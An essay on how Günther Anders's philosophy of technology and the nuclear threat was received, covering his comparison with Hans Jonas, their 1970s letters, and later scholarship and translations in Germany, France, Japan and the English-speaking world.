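# The Reception of Günther Anders: Hans Jonas, Jean-Pierre Dupuy and Enlightened Catastrophism

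## What Anders argued, and how he was first read, 1956–1989

Günther Anders (1902–1992) was a German philosopher and anti-nuclear campaigner. Born Günther Stern in Breslau, he took his doctorate in 1924 with Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology, and also studied under Martin Heidegger. He fled Germany in 1933 and spent most of his exile in the United States, where he worked for a time in a factory. In 1950 he settled in Vienna. There he wrote for the general public, outside the university, and campaigned against nuclear weapons and later the Vietnam War.

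Anders's central claim is that people can now make things whose effects they can neither imagine nor feel. Hans Jonas, a friend from Anders's student days, based an ethics of responsibility on a similar worry in 1979. From 2002, the French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy used Anders's writings in a theory of how to announce a catastrophe so that people avert it.

The claim comes from Anders's *Die Antiquiertheit des Menschen* ("The Obsolescence of Human Beings", 1956), which contains four essays: on machines, on radio and television, on Samuel Beckett's *Waiting for Godot* and on the bomb. Anders told the philosopher Herbert Marcuse in a letter that he had "cobbled together" the book, according to the Political Theology Network's *On the Asynchronicity of Günther Anders*. A second volume followed in 1980. Zill notes in *Vom Verschwinden des Menschen* that Anders presented both volumes as a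 philosophy of technology, or more exactly as a philosophical anthropology for the age of technocracy.

### The Promethean gap

Anders, in *L'obsolescence de l'homme* (2002), the French translation of the first volume, starts from the observation that people do not change as fast as their products do. He calls the growing distance between the two the Promethean gap (*prometheisches Gefälle*), after the Titan who gave humans fire. Marxists had already described one such lag, that of ideas behind economic conditions. Anders thought this was a single case of something much wider, and he listed others:

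- Making and imagining: people can build a hydrogen bomb but cannot picture what it would do.
- Doing and feeling: they can bomb hundreds of thousands to death but can neither mourn them nor repent.
- Knowledge and conscience: they can know what a weapon is for and help to build it untroubled.
- Device and body: machines change every day, while the rocket engineer has practically the same body as the cave dweller.

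The list rests on a simple model of the mind. Each human faculty has a certain reach, beyond which it stops registering differences. Anders writes that people can kill thousands, perhaps picture ten dead, and weep for one at most. The reach of production can grow without limit, that of imagination much less, and that of feeling hardly at all.

Anders considers this unevenness normal in itself, because different faculties have different jobs. It becomes a problem when their reach differs so much that they no longer deal with the same object. His example is a bomber pilot. When a journalist asked the pilot what he had been thinking about on his mission, he said he could not stop thinking about the 175 dollars he still owed on his refrigerator.

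Anders responds to the objection that this is only the familiar difference between abstract thought, which covers any number of cases, and perception, which covers what is in front of us. He grants some connection but replies that destroying a city is something people actually do, not an abstraction, and that they cannot take in their own act.

The figures of ten and one are not measurements, and much of the evidence consists of newspaper anecdotes. Anders admitted that he exaggerated and defended it as a method, arguing that some things are too indistinct to see without enlargement, so the choice is between exaggerating and not knowing. That seems a fair defence of vivid examples, but it is a weaker defence of the general statements about what human beings can and cannot feel on which his argument depends.

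### Promethean shame

The gap between device and body has an emotional side, which Anders called Promethean shame. He first described it in his California diary in March 1942, after visiting a technical exhibition with an acquaintance, T. When one of the more complicated machines started up, T. lowered his eyes, fell silent and hid his hands behind his back. Anders concluded that T. was ashamed of having been born instead of made, because he owed his existence to the blind and ancient process of procreation while engineers had calculated the machines down to the last detail.

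Friends to whom Anders read these entries objected that people are proud of machines, since "we" built them. Anders answered that this "we" is only a word, because ninety-nine per cent of people had no part in building the machines and meet them as strange objects, or as goods they cannot afford. The friends also asked whether T.'s shame was just what Marxists call reification, the reduction of people to things. Anders thought it went a step further, because T. was ashamed that he was *not* a thing. He had taken the side of the machines and judged himself by their standard. An American air force instructor applied the same standard when he told recruits that man, as nature made him, is a "faulty construction".

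Others said they had never seen such shame. Anders replied that people hide their shame, and may even act indifferent to conceal that they are hiding it. This is true of shame in general, but his reply makes the thesis almost impossible to refute, since both blushing and not blushing count as evidence for it. Promethean shame is probably best taken as a suggestive interpretation of certain scenes, and the argument about the bomb does not depend on it.

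### The hydrogen bomb and apocalypse blindness

Anders argued that the bomb had changed the basic question of ethics from how human beings should live together to whether they would continue to exist at all. Earlier moralists had taken humanity's survival for granted. He held that the extermination camps had replaced the old sentence "All men are mortal" with "All men can be killed", and that the bomb had made it possible to kill humanity as a whole. Yet he found that this danger caused less fear than an outbreak of flu would. Although writers talked constantly about an "age of anxiety", he thought his contemporaries were illiterate in fear, a condition he called "apocalypse blindness".

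Anders thought that informing people about the danger would not enable them to imagine or feel it. For example, newspapers printed a message from Albert Einstein to Italian nuclear physicists warning that general annihilation was in view. Someone who read it would know about the danger but, if asked to picture it, might manage only a blur of smoke, blood and ruins in a single city. Their feelings and sense of responsibility would be more limited still. A second article with exact figures on blast and fallout would add to their knowledge without helping them imagine or feel any more.

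Anders thought information could even make matters worse. He observed that people exclaim "I know, I know!" when they want to hear no more. A general or a president has more facts than an infantryman but, in his view, comprehends the danger no better. He concluded that the apocalypse is, by its very nature, in the hands of incompetents.

Anders himself mentions an exception. Scientists, who had the most information, had reacted with alarm, and he called this the first time that fear of the apocalypse had taken hold of people without religion. Their reaction would be surprising if knowledge and fear were as disconnected as he says.

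Another of his explanations, that people take in only what they can do something about, offers part of an answer. He says many Germans probably knew of the camps but did not comprehend what they knew, because any action against the camps seemed ruled out from the start. Nuclear physicists, one might add, had built the weapon and could speak to governments about it. On this reading, blindness depends at least as much on powerlessness as on the limits of human feeling, and information might do more good among people who can act on it.

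Anders also gave two historical causes. One was the belief in progress, from which several generations had learned to expect a future that always improves and never ends. People kept this expectation even after they lost the belief. The other was modern work. An employee in a large firm contributes to a product without choosing its purpose, and everyone regards the work as respectable whatever it produces. Anders compared this to the Nazi trials, where defendants seemed sincerely offended when the court asked them to answer personally for what they had done. The camp employee, as he put it, had not "acted" but done a job. He insisted that this excused nobody, but meant that the conditions for such crimes still existed in any ordinary factory or office.

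### Moral imagination and the rule about possessions

Anders argued that imagination and feeling had fallen behind what people do, and that the one decisive moral task of the time was to educate the moral imagination until it caught up. In an English-language text that The Brooklyn Rail quotes, he told his readers to "violently widen the narrow capacity" of their imagination. He wanted imagination to reach across time as well as space. He wrote that people treat the year 2500 as no concern of theirs, although the consequences of their acts already reach that far.

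Anders proposed "moral stretching exercises" but thought it impossible to describe them beyond the moment when a person resolves to begin, and he accepted a comparison with the techniques of mystics. He did not know whether feeling can be stretched at all, but he argued that the moralist must demand the attempt, since only trying will show whether it can succeed. That is reasonable up to a point. But if nobody can describe an exercise, nobody can tell whether it has failed, and this makes it the weakest part of his theory.

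Anders himself saw another difficulty in asking people to remodel themselves, since elsewhere in the book he attacks "human engineering", the attempt to remodel people to suit their machines. He answered that the engineers adapt people to devices, while he wanted people to catch up with the devices and haul them in, as a sailor hauls in a rope. He was not hostile to machines in general. Dries (2018) points out in *Günther Anders aktuell* that Anders called the human capacity to build and organise on a huge scale magnificent in itself.

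Anders's other practical proposal was that people should own only things whose maxims could also be the maxims of their own conduct. A maxim, in Immanuel Kant's ethics, is the rule a person acts on, and Kant asked people to act only on rules they could will for everyone. Anders applied this test to objects instead of intentions because he thought that having certain things is already a way of acting. The bomb, he argued, threatens others merely by existing, even if Saint Francis of Assisi owned it. Nor can anyone test it harmlessly, because every test uses the whole earth as its laboratory. Anders named Aikichi Kuboyama, a Japanese fisherman who died in 1954 after fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test reached his boat, some 130 kilometres from the explosion.

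Under the rule, people should work out what a thing does to others regardless of its owner's wishes, ask whether they would adopt that as a principle, and get rid of the thing if not. The bomb fails this test because its effects always exceed its target, which makes its "principle" that everything may be destroyed. Anders concluded that those who have the bomb are nihilists in practice, however kind and honest they may be at home.

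The test is much harder to apply to other objects, because it is unclear how anyone could infer a principle from a television set. It is also hard to reconcile with the opening of the same book, where Anders says that devices form a single system, that whoever gives up one of them gives up all, and that a private strike changes nothing. Most people do not own a bomb, and of them he demanded something different, that anyone who has understood the danger must make others see it or share the guilt. He later proposed a collective measure, the "product strike", in which workers and scientists pledge to refuse work that contributes to destruction.

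### The 1979 preface and the first German readers

In October 1979 Anders wrote a preface for the fifth edition of the first volume. He retracted nothing from his essay on the bomb and thought it more important than before, because nuclear power stations now distracted people from nuclear war. He explained that the second volume was late because academic theorising about the threat had seemed indecent to him, and he had spent most of the intervening years opposing nuclear weapons and the war in Vietnam.

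Anders softened his criticism of television somewhat. He granted that pictures from Vietnam had opened the eyes of thousands of Americans and helped to end the war, so pictures were better than nothing. This concession matters for his whole theory because it means that feeling can sometimes catch up with distant events if people see them. It is doubtful that this helps with the bomb, because nobody can film a final war in advance.

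He also insisted that his observations had been diagnoses, not prognoses. He said they described a condition that already existed in 1956, which took no visionary gift to see. Yet he ended the preface by wishing that none of his *prognoses* would come true. If this was a slip, it is understandable, because he claimed to observe the gap and the blindness, but they mattered because of a catastrophe that had not happened.

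By Anders's own account, his verdict on the mass media drew little response when the book came out. Still, the publisher issued an unabridged special edition in 1961. That same year, his correspondence with Claude Eatherly, an American pilot who had taken part in the Hiroshima mission, appeared and became a bestseller. *Endzeitstimmungsbild* (Dries and Walker, 2023) traces the reception of *Endzeit und Zeitenende*, Anders's 1972 collection of essays on the nuclear situation. The collection appeared at a bad time, because the protest movement of the 1950s and 1960s had faded and Vietnam and pollution had taken over public attention. The first printing was 3,300 copies.

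It did find serious reviewers. Hermann Mörchen, a former student of Heidegger, wrote about it in the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* under the heading "Kassandra". In *Die Zeit* the essayist Jean Améry, who had survived Auschwitz, called Anders the most lucid critic of the technological world. He praised Anders for avoiding both the naivety of people who simply fear technology and that of people who explain everything by economics.

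Anders reached a wider public during the missile debate. In 1981, two years after NATO decided to station new nuclear missiles in Europe, the publisher reissued the collection as *Die atomare Drohung* ("The Nuclear Threat"), and four more printings followed by 1986. The critic Werner Fuld reported that thousands had read Anders's theses at the Protestant church congress in Hamburg in 1981. Volker Beck, then a psychology student, called the collection a key book and wrote to Anders that the peace movement had "finally" discovered him. About 13,000 copies had been sold by the end of the decade. Dries and Walker say that research is still needed on how far the book influenced what the movement thought or did. Anders lost some of this goodwill in December 1986, when he called for violence against the nuclear lobby and even close companions would not follow him.

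Academics paid Anders little attention throughout this period. Dries attributes this largely to Anders's position as an outsider, which Anders rather enjoyed, and to his decision to stop writing only for academics. Phenomenologists, Marxists and philosophers of technology all overlooked him. He had done little to win over academic philosophers, writing in 1956 that they turn the blows of reality into "problems" only once the victims are dead and forgotten. The student left had its own reasons to overlook him, since he told it in 1968 that interpreting the changes technology was already making was at least as urgent as changing the world.

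Anders corresponded with Theodor W. Adorno, Ernst Bloch, Max Horkheimer, Marcuse and Helmuth Plessner, some of the best-known German philosophers of the century. Their letters are published in *Gut, dass wir einmal die hot potatoes ausgraben*. This private contact did not lead to academic discussion of his work. One exception was the sociologist Ulrich Beck, who referred to him explicitly in *Risikogesellschaft* ("Risk Society"), published in 1986, the year of the Chernobyl accident. Beck popularized a point that Anders had made about fallout decades earlier, that such dangers do not stop at borders.

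## Hans Jonas and the question of influence, 1974–1984

In 1979, the year Anders wrote his new preface, Hans Jonas (1903–1993) published his book on ethics, *Das Prinzip Verantwortung*, which appeared in English in 1984 as *The Imperative of Responsibility*. Jonas had studied under Heidegger, become an expert on the ancient Gnostic religions, and fought in the British army against Germany. After the war he worked on a philosophy of living things. *Rethinking Responsibility in a Planetary Age* (Chacón Aguirre, 2023) reports that the 1979 book sold more than 200,000 copies in Germany alone, many times more than Anders's collected essays on the bomb. Yet much of what Jonas wrote about technology, fear and imagination resembles what Anders had published in 1956, and they discussed the resemblance in letters.

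### The argument of *The Imperative of Responsibility*

In *Technology and Responsibility*, a lecture to scholars of religion in Los Angeles, Jonas (1972) began by arguing that all earlier moral rules concern people alive at the same time. "Love thy neighbor" and Kant's demand to treat others as ends both apply to someone who is alive now and within reach. This made sense while human power was small. In the chorus from Sophocles' *Antigone* that Jonas quotes, people plough the earth year after year and it remains unwearied. Because people could not do nature lasting harm, they had no responsibility for it, and a good person needed no science to know what to do.

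In Jonas's view, modern technology changes this because its effects spread across the planet, last for generations and accumulate. People keep acting in conditions that earlier actions have altered, so experience is a poor guide. Knowledge therefore becomes a duty, but when people cannot predict the effects of what they are able to do, they should admit their ignorance and hold back. Human beings have also become an object of technology. Jonas discussed slowing ageing, controlling behaviour with drugs or electrodes in the brain, and controlling the genetics of future people.

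From this he drew a new imperative, given in the lecture and repeated in the book, that people should act so that the effects of their actions are "compatible with the permanence of genuine human life". Jonas pointed out that Kant's test for maxims could not justify this imperative. It excludes only self-contradictory maxims, and there is no contradiction in wanting present generations to live well at the cost of humanity's later end. His own rule concerns real consequences, and he addressed it to public policy more than to private conduct, because only collective action has effects on this scale. It also requires more than survival, since a humanity kept docile by drugs might last for ever without living a genuinely human life.

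Jonas proposed a "heuristics of fear" as a method for discovering what counts as genuine. He argued that people recognise an evil sooner than a good, and often learn what they value only when they might lose it. Dinneen (2014), in *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'*, sets out the steps. One forms an idea of a technology's distant effects, using science and, where science runs out, imagination. One then lets oneself fear those effects and notices what one recoils from losing. Jonas used Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* as an example. The scenario does not have to be likely, because its purpose is to reveal a principle.

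Jonas distinguished this fear from the fear of violent death in Thomas Hobbes's political theory. The fear of violent death arises by itself when danger is near, whereas hardly anyone spontaneously fears for people who will live in three hundred years. Jonas therefore made it a duty to imagine their fate, and a further duty to educate one's feelings so that they respond to it.

For actual decisions, Jonas added the rule that the bad prognosis should take priority over the good one, because the stakes are enormous and nobody can predict well enough to know which forecast is right. The rule rests on a prohibition against staking the existence or the essence of humanity as a whole on the outcome of an action, however good the odds. Chernilo (2017), in *Responsibility*, quotes a passage in which Jonas compares such a gamble with suicide. Jonas argues that humanity has no right to die, though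 an individual may in some circumstances, and that nobody can assume future people would consent to their own non-existence.

Jonas's hardest task was to show that humanity ought to exist. He rejected the common view that no "ought" follows from an "is". He argued that every organism works to keep itself alive, so its existence is already a value for itself, and that purposes belong to nature before any human being assigns them. He took it as self-evident that a world with purposes is better than a world without any. In his view, only human beings can take responsibility for this, and that ability obliges them to do so. His main example is a newborn, whose mere breathing, he thought, obliges the people around it to care for it.

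Chacón Aguirre accepts the example of the baby but doubts that it extends to every living thing. The example also fits duties to the future poorly, since the baby already exists and future people do not. Jonas held that the duty concerns "the idea of Man" and not future individuals, but an idea does not move us as a baby does. He acknowledged the limits of his foundation in an endnote that Dinneen points out, where he calls his axiom somewhat of an *argumentum ad hominem* because it "exploits a spontaneous preference" for one of two logically possible views. Most people probably share that preference, but the metaphysics gives no compelling reason to anyone who does not.

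### Objections: too many prohibitions, and rule by experts

The priority of the bad prognosis seems to forbid too much, because one can easily imagine a disaster following from almost any new technology. Jonas could answer that his rule covers only threats to humanity as a whole, not ordinary risks, even large ones. This answer works reasonably well for threats to humanity's existence but less well for threats to its "essence". In 1972 Jonas worried that much longer lives would leave a world with few young people and little spontaneity. He did not give a verdict, but someone who shared the worry could use the rule to stop research on ageing. The rule also does not help when both using a technology and refusing it might end in catastrophe.

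Jonas conceded that he was one-sided. At the end of the book he appealed to Aristotle's advice to lean away from the fault to which one is more prone, and he thought people were more prone to put too much hope in technology. This is sensible as a corrective, but a corrective is needed only as long as people are too hopeful, whereas Jonas had presented the rule as following from an absolute prohibition.

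He also defended prophets whose warnings prove false. People prophesy doom to prevent it, he argued, so it would be very unjust to mock the "alarmists" later because things did not turn out so badly: "To have been wrong may be their merit." The "may" is necessary because a disaster can fail to arrive either because a warning worked or because there was never any danger, and only evidence about how people responded can tell the two cases apart. Dupuy, who drew on Jonas as well as Anders, later built a theory around this difficulty.

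Chernilo instead worries about people alive today who cannot lead a decent life. They might need to use up resources that Jonas would save for later generations, and Jonas gives no threshold for how much they should have to sacrifice.

The political objection is that the right policy would depend on forecasts most people cannot assess and fears most people do not feel, which seems to leave the decision to experts. Jonas himself leaned this way. He had said in 1972 that elected governments respond only to present interests, while "the unborn are powerless". In the book he considered whether a "well-intentioned, well-informed tyranny" might cope better with an ecological emergency than liberal democracy, and whether rulers might have to use what Plato called a noble lie. Chernilo describes the outcome as a benevolent technocracy and thinks Jonas was wrongly impressed by central planning in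 the socialist countries. He also finds Jonas inconsistent, because if people's capacity to govern themselves is what makes human life worth preserving, Jonas should have been slower to give up on democracy.

Dinneen defends Jonas by reading these passages as a further use of the heuristics of fear. On this reading, Jonas describes the tyranny so that people will cut their consumption voluntarily and make it unnecessary. Some passages support this reading. Jonas wanted a solution "freely if possible, compelled if necessary", and hoped that the grim truth might inspire the many as well as the few. But he also doubted that privileged people would give up anything of their own accord. And if his remarks on tyranny are meant to scare readers, it is hard to know which of his other claims to take at face value.

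Chacón Aguirre sees no easy answer to the charge of guardianship, but he points to later developments in German law. Germany wrote responsibility for future generations into its constitution in 1994, and in 2021 its constitutional court ruled against a law that, in his account, would have violated a "fundamental right to a future in accordance with human dignity". This seems the better reply, because a democracy gave future people some legal weight through an ordinary constitutional amendment, without a tyrant or a noble lie.

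### Where Jonas and Anders differ

Anders rejected rule from above. Grelz (2025), in *Are We Creating a "World Without Us"?*, notes that Anders expected a new authoritarian order to widen the Promethean gap, because it would take still more decisions away from people. He meant his own imperative, about which things one may have, for each person to carry out.

On most other points the two men seem to agree. Both thought that inherited ethics no longer sufficed, feared that people might lose their humanity even if they survived, and made it a duty to imagine the worst and be afraid of it. Toya (2018) complains in *テクノロジーと想像力* ("Technology and Imagination") that these similarities have often led scholars to treat the two as interchangeable.

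He makes a partial exception for the philosopher Konrad Paul Liessmann, a leading authority on Anders, whose *Verzweiflung und Verantwortung* (2003) argued that Anders and Jonas started from the same problem, humanity's power to destroy itself, and gave answers that could hardly be more different. Jonas tried to ground duty in being itself. Anders consistently denied that one can derive what ought to be from what is, and he campaigned against the bomb without such a foundation, as an act of revolt. Anders also concluded from Auschwitz that there is no God, while Jonas kept a God who is good but was powerless to prevent it. Liessmann still thought they shared an aim, an ethics that would preserve human life on earth.

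Anders's position is not obviously weaker than Jonas's for lacking a foundation. Jonas admits that his axiom relies on a preference for purpose over purposelessness, while Anders starts from a preference for humanity's survival. Anders has no argument for someone who does not mind if humanity ends, but Jonas's argument would probably not persuade that person either.

Toya thinks Liessmann overlooked that Anders and Jonas diagnosed different problems. Anders was concerned that human faculties no longer match one another, and Jonas that modern science and technology treat nature as having no value in itself. On that view, there is no standard by which to condemn anything, and an atomic bomb counts as progress because it is technically better at destroying. Anders therefore wanted people to use imagination to grasp how destructive their products are, whereas Jonas wanted them to use it to discover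 what in human life deserves protection.

Toya's distinction is useful but a little too sharp. Jonas also complained of a mismatch in 1972, when he described "the excess of our power to act over our power to foresee" and over our power to evaluate and judge. His mismatch is between power and wisdom, whereas Anders's is mainly between power and feeling.

Their disagreement about the bomb goes deeper. In an interview that Toya quotes, Jonas recalled that the bomb had been the turning point of Anders's philosophy but had never shaken Jonas himself nearly as much. He was alarmed by the peaceful use of technology for profit and comfort, which has side effects nobody intends, and he called it a time bomb. He thought the danger of nuclear weapons was so plain that states could agree to reduce them without any special philosophy. Anders's theory of apocalypse blindness contradicts this. The peace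 movement of the early 1980s lends Jonas some support, since a great many people did become afraid, but it came more than thirty years after Hiroshima and in response to particular missiles. Anders's account of why people fail to feel distant effects may fit Jonas's slow disasters better than it fits the bomb.

Rasini (2022), in *Sulla possibilità del futuro* ("On the Possibility of the Future"), argues that Jonas and Anders differed mainly in how they saw the future. Jonas thought it was in danger but still open. Anders believed that people will build whatever they can and use whatever they have built, so the bomb had already begun the last age of history. On Rasini's reading, Anders considered the future lost and thought that people could only prolong the present. He distrusted hope because it encourages people to wait, while Jonas kept some hope, including a paradoxical hope that catastrophes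 might educate people.

This probably makes Anders more fatalistic than he was in 1956. In a passage Rasini quotes, he speaks of a *possible* absence of future, which might come the day after tomorrow or in the seventh generation. In practice, too, someone who tries to prolong the present indefinitely will do much the same things as someone who tries to keep the future open, though they differ in whether they ever expect the danger to pass.

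### The letters of 1973 and 1974

The similarities do not prove that Jonas borrowed from Anders. Jonas was a year younger, had studied with some of the same teachers and had fled the same regime. The political philosopher Hannah Arendt, Jonas's close friend and Anders's first wife, could also have passed ideas between them. Rasini nevertheless considers it certain that Jonas's heuristics of fear has its roots in reflections like Anders's, and Grelz looked for evidence in Jonas's papers at the University of Konstanz.

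In a 1973 letter, Anders complained to Jonas, with some sarcasm, that he had found an extraordinary resemblance to his own positions in one of Jonas's works, down to particular formulations. Rasini, who cites the letter from Anders's papers in Vienna, suggests that the work was the 1972 lecture, which had appeared in the journal *Social Research*. In the lecture, Jonas credits Arendt with a term but does not mention Anders.

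Grelz reports that before Jonas reprinted the lecture in his *Philosophical Essays* (1974), he wrote to Anders to apologise for placing himself too close to Anders's arguments. Anders sent a friendly reply, saying that there was still much to say about technology and responsibility and that, having read the book, he was proud of Jonas, as a son is proud of his father. Grelz cites two letters, dated 24 January and 11 August 1974, which she attributes to Anders. She gives no separate reference for Jonas's apology, so its date and wording remain unclear.

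The exchange shows that both men saw the resemblance, and that Jonas knew of Anders's arguments about five years before he published *The Imperative of Responsibility*. It does not show that he took anything from them. If he was answering the sarcastic letter, the apology may have been an admission of influence, but it may also have been a courtesy to an old friend who felt overlooked. He could have apologised for not citing Anders even if he had reached the same ideas independently. It is also unclear which of Anders's writings Jonas had read, or when.

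Jonas had already formulated the imperative in September 1972, so it cannot have come out of this correspondence. If he owed it to Anders, he must have read or heard him earlier. That is quite possible, since the two had known each other for some fifty years, but neither Grelz nor Rasini cites a document that shows it.

Jonas's changing view of fear is better evidence of influence than the apology, though still circumstantial. In the 1972 lecture he said that fear can work when we ourselves are in danger but "fails us towards the more distant prospects", and he wondered whether only a sense of the sacred could take its place. In the 1974 volume he recommended a "healthy fear of our own 'Promethean' power". By 1979 he wanted people to train themselves to fear for distant generations, which is very close to the stretching of feeling that Anders had demanded in 1956. So Jonas moved towards Anders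 on this point in the years when they were writing to each other about how similar their views were. But he could have reached the same idea by trying to fix the weakness he had noticed in 1972.

More evidence may well turn up. Archivportal-D's *Prinzip Verantwortung. Letters*, a catalogue record of Jonas's papers, lists Anders among his correspondents about the book between 1979 and 1988, and the *Hans Jonas Handbuch* (2021) has a chapter by Ginger Isabelle Kokorin on the letters between the two. Scholars disagree about how close the two men were. Grelz speaks of a lifelong intellectual friendship. Rasini thinks each had a real bond with Arendt rather than with the other, and notes that Jonas mentions Anders only in passing in his memoirs and calls him ambitious and vain.

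### The comparison with Karl Jaspers

Grelz asks the same question about the philosopher Karl Jaspers, who gave a radio lecture on the atomic bomb in 1956, the year Anders published *Die Antiquiertheit des Menschen*, and later expanded it into a book. She considers influence unlikely here, though not impossible. Anders and Arendt had stayed with Jaspers in Heidelberg in the late 1920s, and in April 1958 Anders asked Arendt to draw Jaspers's attention to an article Anders had written about the bomb. There is no evidence that she did, or that Jaspers ever read Anders's book. Around 1930, long before the bomb, Jaspers had already written about humanity's approaching ruin. He also based responsibility on reason, whereas Anders and Jonas relied on imagination.

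Grelz adds that Anders disliked both the lecture and the book and thought their tone would move nobody. This is weaker evidence, because Anders's opinion of Jaspers doesn't show what Jaspers had read. Her verdict is better supported by the fact that she found no letter in which Jaspers acknowledged, as Jonas did, that he had come close to Anders.

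## Translation and scholarship since 1990

In 1990 nobody had yet translated the whole of *Die Antiquiertheit des Menschen* into French or English, and academics in the German-speaking countries had written little about it. That year Konrad Paul Liessmann organised a colloquium on Anders in Vienna. Tonaki (2013), in *Günther Anders en France*, treats this as the moment when the long neglect of Anders ended, because speakers discussed so many sides of the work for the first time, including its debt to Husserl and Heidegger, its theory of the media and its account of the atomic age. The colloquium took place in the city hall and not at the university, as Dries (2017) points out in *Im Pilgerschritt auf guten Wegen?*

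In 1992, the year Anders died, Liessmann published the proceedings as *Günther Anders kontrovers*, the journal *Text + Kritik* devoted an issue to Anders, and Elke Schubert published a short biography.

Universities were slower to respond. At least four people wrote doctoral theses on Anders between 1990 and 1996, but hardly anyone responded to their work, and most of these early scholars ended up in other professions. Dries compares the history of the field to the pilgrim's step, a dance of several steps forward and then one or two back. He counts about twenty books on Anders between 1989 and 2002, more than forty by 2017, and over seventy articles in the five years to 2017. He cites these figures against scholars who still open by complaining that nobody writes about Anders. The field was still small compared with scholarship on Hannah Arendt, for whom a bibliography lists more than fifty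 books and articles from 2001 alone.

Anders's papers are now in the literary archive of the Austrian National Library in Vienna and are open to researchers. A project led by Liessmann and the archive's director, Bernhard Fetz, produced the edition of Anders's letters to Adorno, Marcuse and others. In *Nachgefragt bei der Günther-Anders-Forschungsstelle* (2024), Dries recounts founding the International Günther Anders Society in 2012 with the publisher Wolfgang Beck and several others. The society awards a prize for critical thinking every two years and has published an online journal since 2017. In November 2017 it held the first sizeable conference on Anders at a university, with 22 speakers from seven countries. The University of Freiburg, where Anders took his doctorate, opened a research centre in August 2023 with start-up money from two private foundations, one connected with Anders's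 publisher, C.H. Beck.

The field is still small. Dries heads the centre, chairs the society and co-edited the English translation, so much of what is known about the state of research comes from someone with an interest in promoting it. He nonetheless openly acknowledges that there is no collected edition, which Anders might not have wanted, and no satisfactory biography. Anders's childhood is very well documented, however, because his parents, both psychologists, kept diaries on their three children until they were fourteen or fifteen.

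### The French translations

Anders published in France long before he had a readership there. During his exile in Paris he placed two papers in the journal *Recherches philosophiques*, in 1934 and 1936, and the philosopher Emmanuel Levinas helped with the translation. Anders recalled in a letter that Jean-Paul Sartre had told him these papers were decisive for the idea, in *Being and Nothingness*, that people are condemned to freedom. Anders's own account seems to be the only evidence for this. The manuscript of his 1956 book did not persuade Sartre, or the Christian existentialist Gabriel Marcel, to bring out a French version. Tonaki mentions Gilles Deleuze, who cited one of the early papers in 1969, as a very rare exception to the general silence about Anders in France.

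The neglect of Anders began to ease in December 1992, when *Austriaca*, a journal of Austrian studies in Rouen, published an issue on him. It contained two interviews and twelve articles, four of them in German, but relatively little about technology or nuclear weapons. A small publisher, Titanic, published the essay on the bomb in 1995, and the journal *Conférence* printed a chapter of the second volume in 1999. Christophe David's translation of the complete first volume followed in 2002.

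In a note, the publishers of the 2002 translation blamed its delay of nearly half a century on the book's difficulty and French publishers' habitual slowness with translations. They also thought that Anders's descriptions of everyday life seemed trivial to professional philosophers, while his philosophical vocabulary put off the readers best placed to understand his social criticism. Anders had wanted to avoid writing for specialists, and the publishers judged that he had partly failed. This can't be the whole explanation, since the same mixture had not kept the book from reaching a fifth edition in Germany.

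In the note, the publishers also warn readers not to see Anders merely as a "precursor" who roughly sketched a critique that others later completed with more rigour. They do not name these others, but they probably had in mind Guy Debord, whose *Society of the Spectacle* came out in 1967, since they are discussing how the mass media organise appearances. They argue that Anders never believed modern technology could be liberating, and that his criticism therefore still applies to electronic networks and biotechnology. But an author who expects little good from new technology will seem to have foreseen whatever harm it does. The publishers do not identify anything Anders saw that the later critics missed, which they would need to do to show that he was more than a precursor.

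Dries, by contrast, recommends treating Anders as a forerunner (*Vorläufer*). He borrows the word from the philosopher Lucien Goldmann, who used it for an essayist who announces a system without working it out. Dries and the French publishers disagree less than it seems, because the publishers were defending Anders against people who thought they had already surpassed him, while Dries wants scholars to stop explaining Anders and start continuing his work.

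In 2007 Christophe David and Karin Parienti-Maire edited an issue of the journal *Tumultes* on Anders. It had more than 400 pages and over twenty contributors, and included nine texts by Anders not previously published in French. Dupuy wrote a preface for the French edition of Anders's Hiroshima writings in 2008, and David's translation of the second volume of *The Obsolescence of Man* came out in 2011.

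The publishers of the first volume had thought the second more uneven and, by 1980, less decisive. Wuillème (2011), reviewing the second volume in *Günther Anders, L'obsolescence de l'homme*, found an idea relevant to present readers on every page. He explains that Anders distinguished three industrial revolutions. In the first, machines took over production, and in the second they began to make other machines. In the third, people come to treat whatever is technically possible as obligatory. Anders's examples included cloning, artificial insemination and the bomb. He summed up this attitude in a parody of Kant, which tells people to act on maxims that could be those of the apparatus they belong to. The parody reverses the first volume's rule, which tested things by the standard of human conduct.

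Anders described media audiences as isolated individuals with no power over events. Wuillème considers the counterexample of the Arab uprisings, in which people had just used information technology to organise against their governments, and suggests that those in power might adapt to this use of the media too. That may be right, but it is a prediction about governments, and Anders's description of audiences still seems too general.

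Japan's example suggests that translation alone did not make Anders widely read. Takayoshi Aoki's Japanese translation of both volumes of *Die Antiquiertheit des Menschen* appeared in 1994, well before either volume was available in French, and Japanese versions of the Hiroshima diary and the Eatherly letters date from 1960 and 1962. Yet Tonaki reported in 2013 that hardly anyone in Japan read Anders and that both Hiroshima books had long been out of print. In France, people applied Anders's work as well as translating it. David, for example, organised a lecture series on nuclear energy in 2009. The Fukushima accident of 2011 then gave readers a new reason to take an interest in Anders, and both Tonaki and Wuillème refer to it.

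### The English translations

The left-wing quarterly *Dissent* printed extracts from Anders's main work in 1956, the year it came out, but American readers had to wait almost seventy years for the rest. His correspondence with Eatherly appeared in English as *Burning Conscience* in 1961.

Scholarship in English came before the translation. Paul van Dijk's study *Anthropology in the Age of Technology* appeared in 2000, and Bischof, Dawsey and Fetz later edited the essay collection *The Life and Work of Günther Anders*. Modernism/modernity's *Christopher John Müller* records that Müller, who teaches in Sydney, published *Prometheanism* in 2016, a book built around his translation of the essay on Promethean shame. Babette Babich's book on Anders's philosophy of technology followed in 2021.

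Müller and Mellor (2019) edited *Utopia Inverted*, a special issue of the journal *Thesis Eleven*. In their editorial, they put the number of books on Anders in German, French and Italian at more than fifty. The issue includes part of a late essay, "Language and End Time", which Anders intended for the unfinished third volume of *Die Antiquiertheit*. In it he asks whether any language could make people fully comprehend a man-made apocalypse, and rejects both philosophical jargon and the supposedly objective language of nuclear scientists. The essay takes the problem of moral imagination a little further than the first volume (1956), because it gives writers something specific to change, namely their language.

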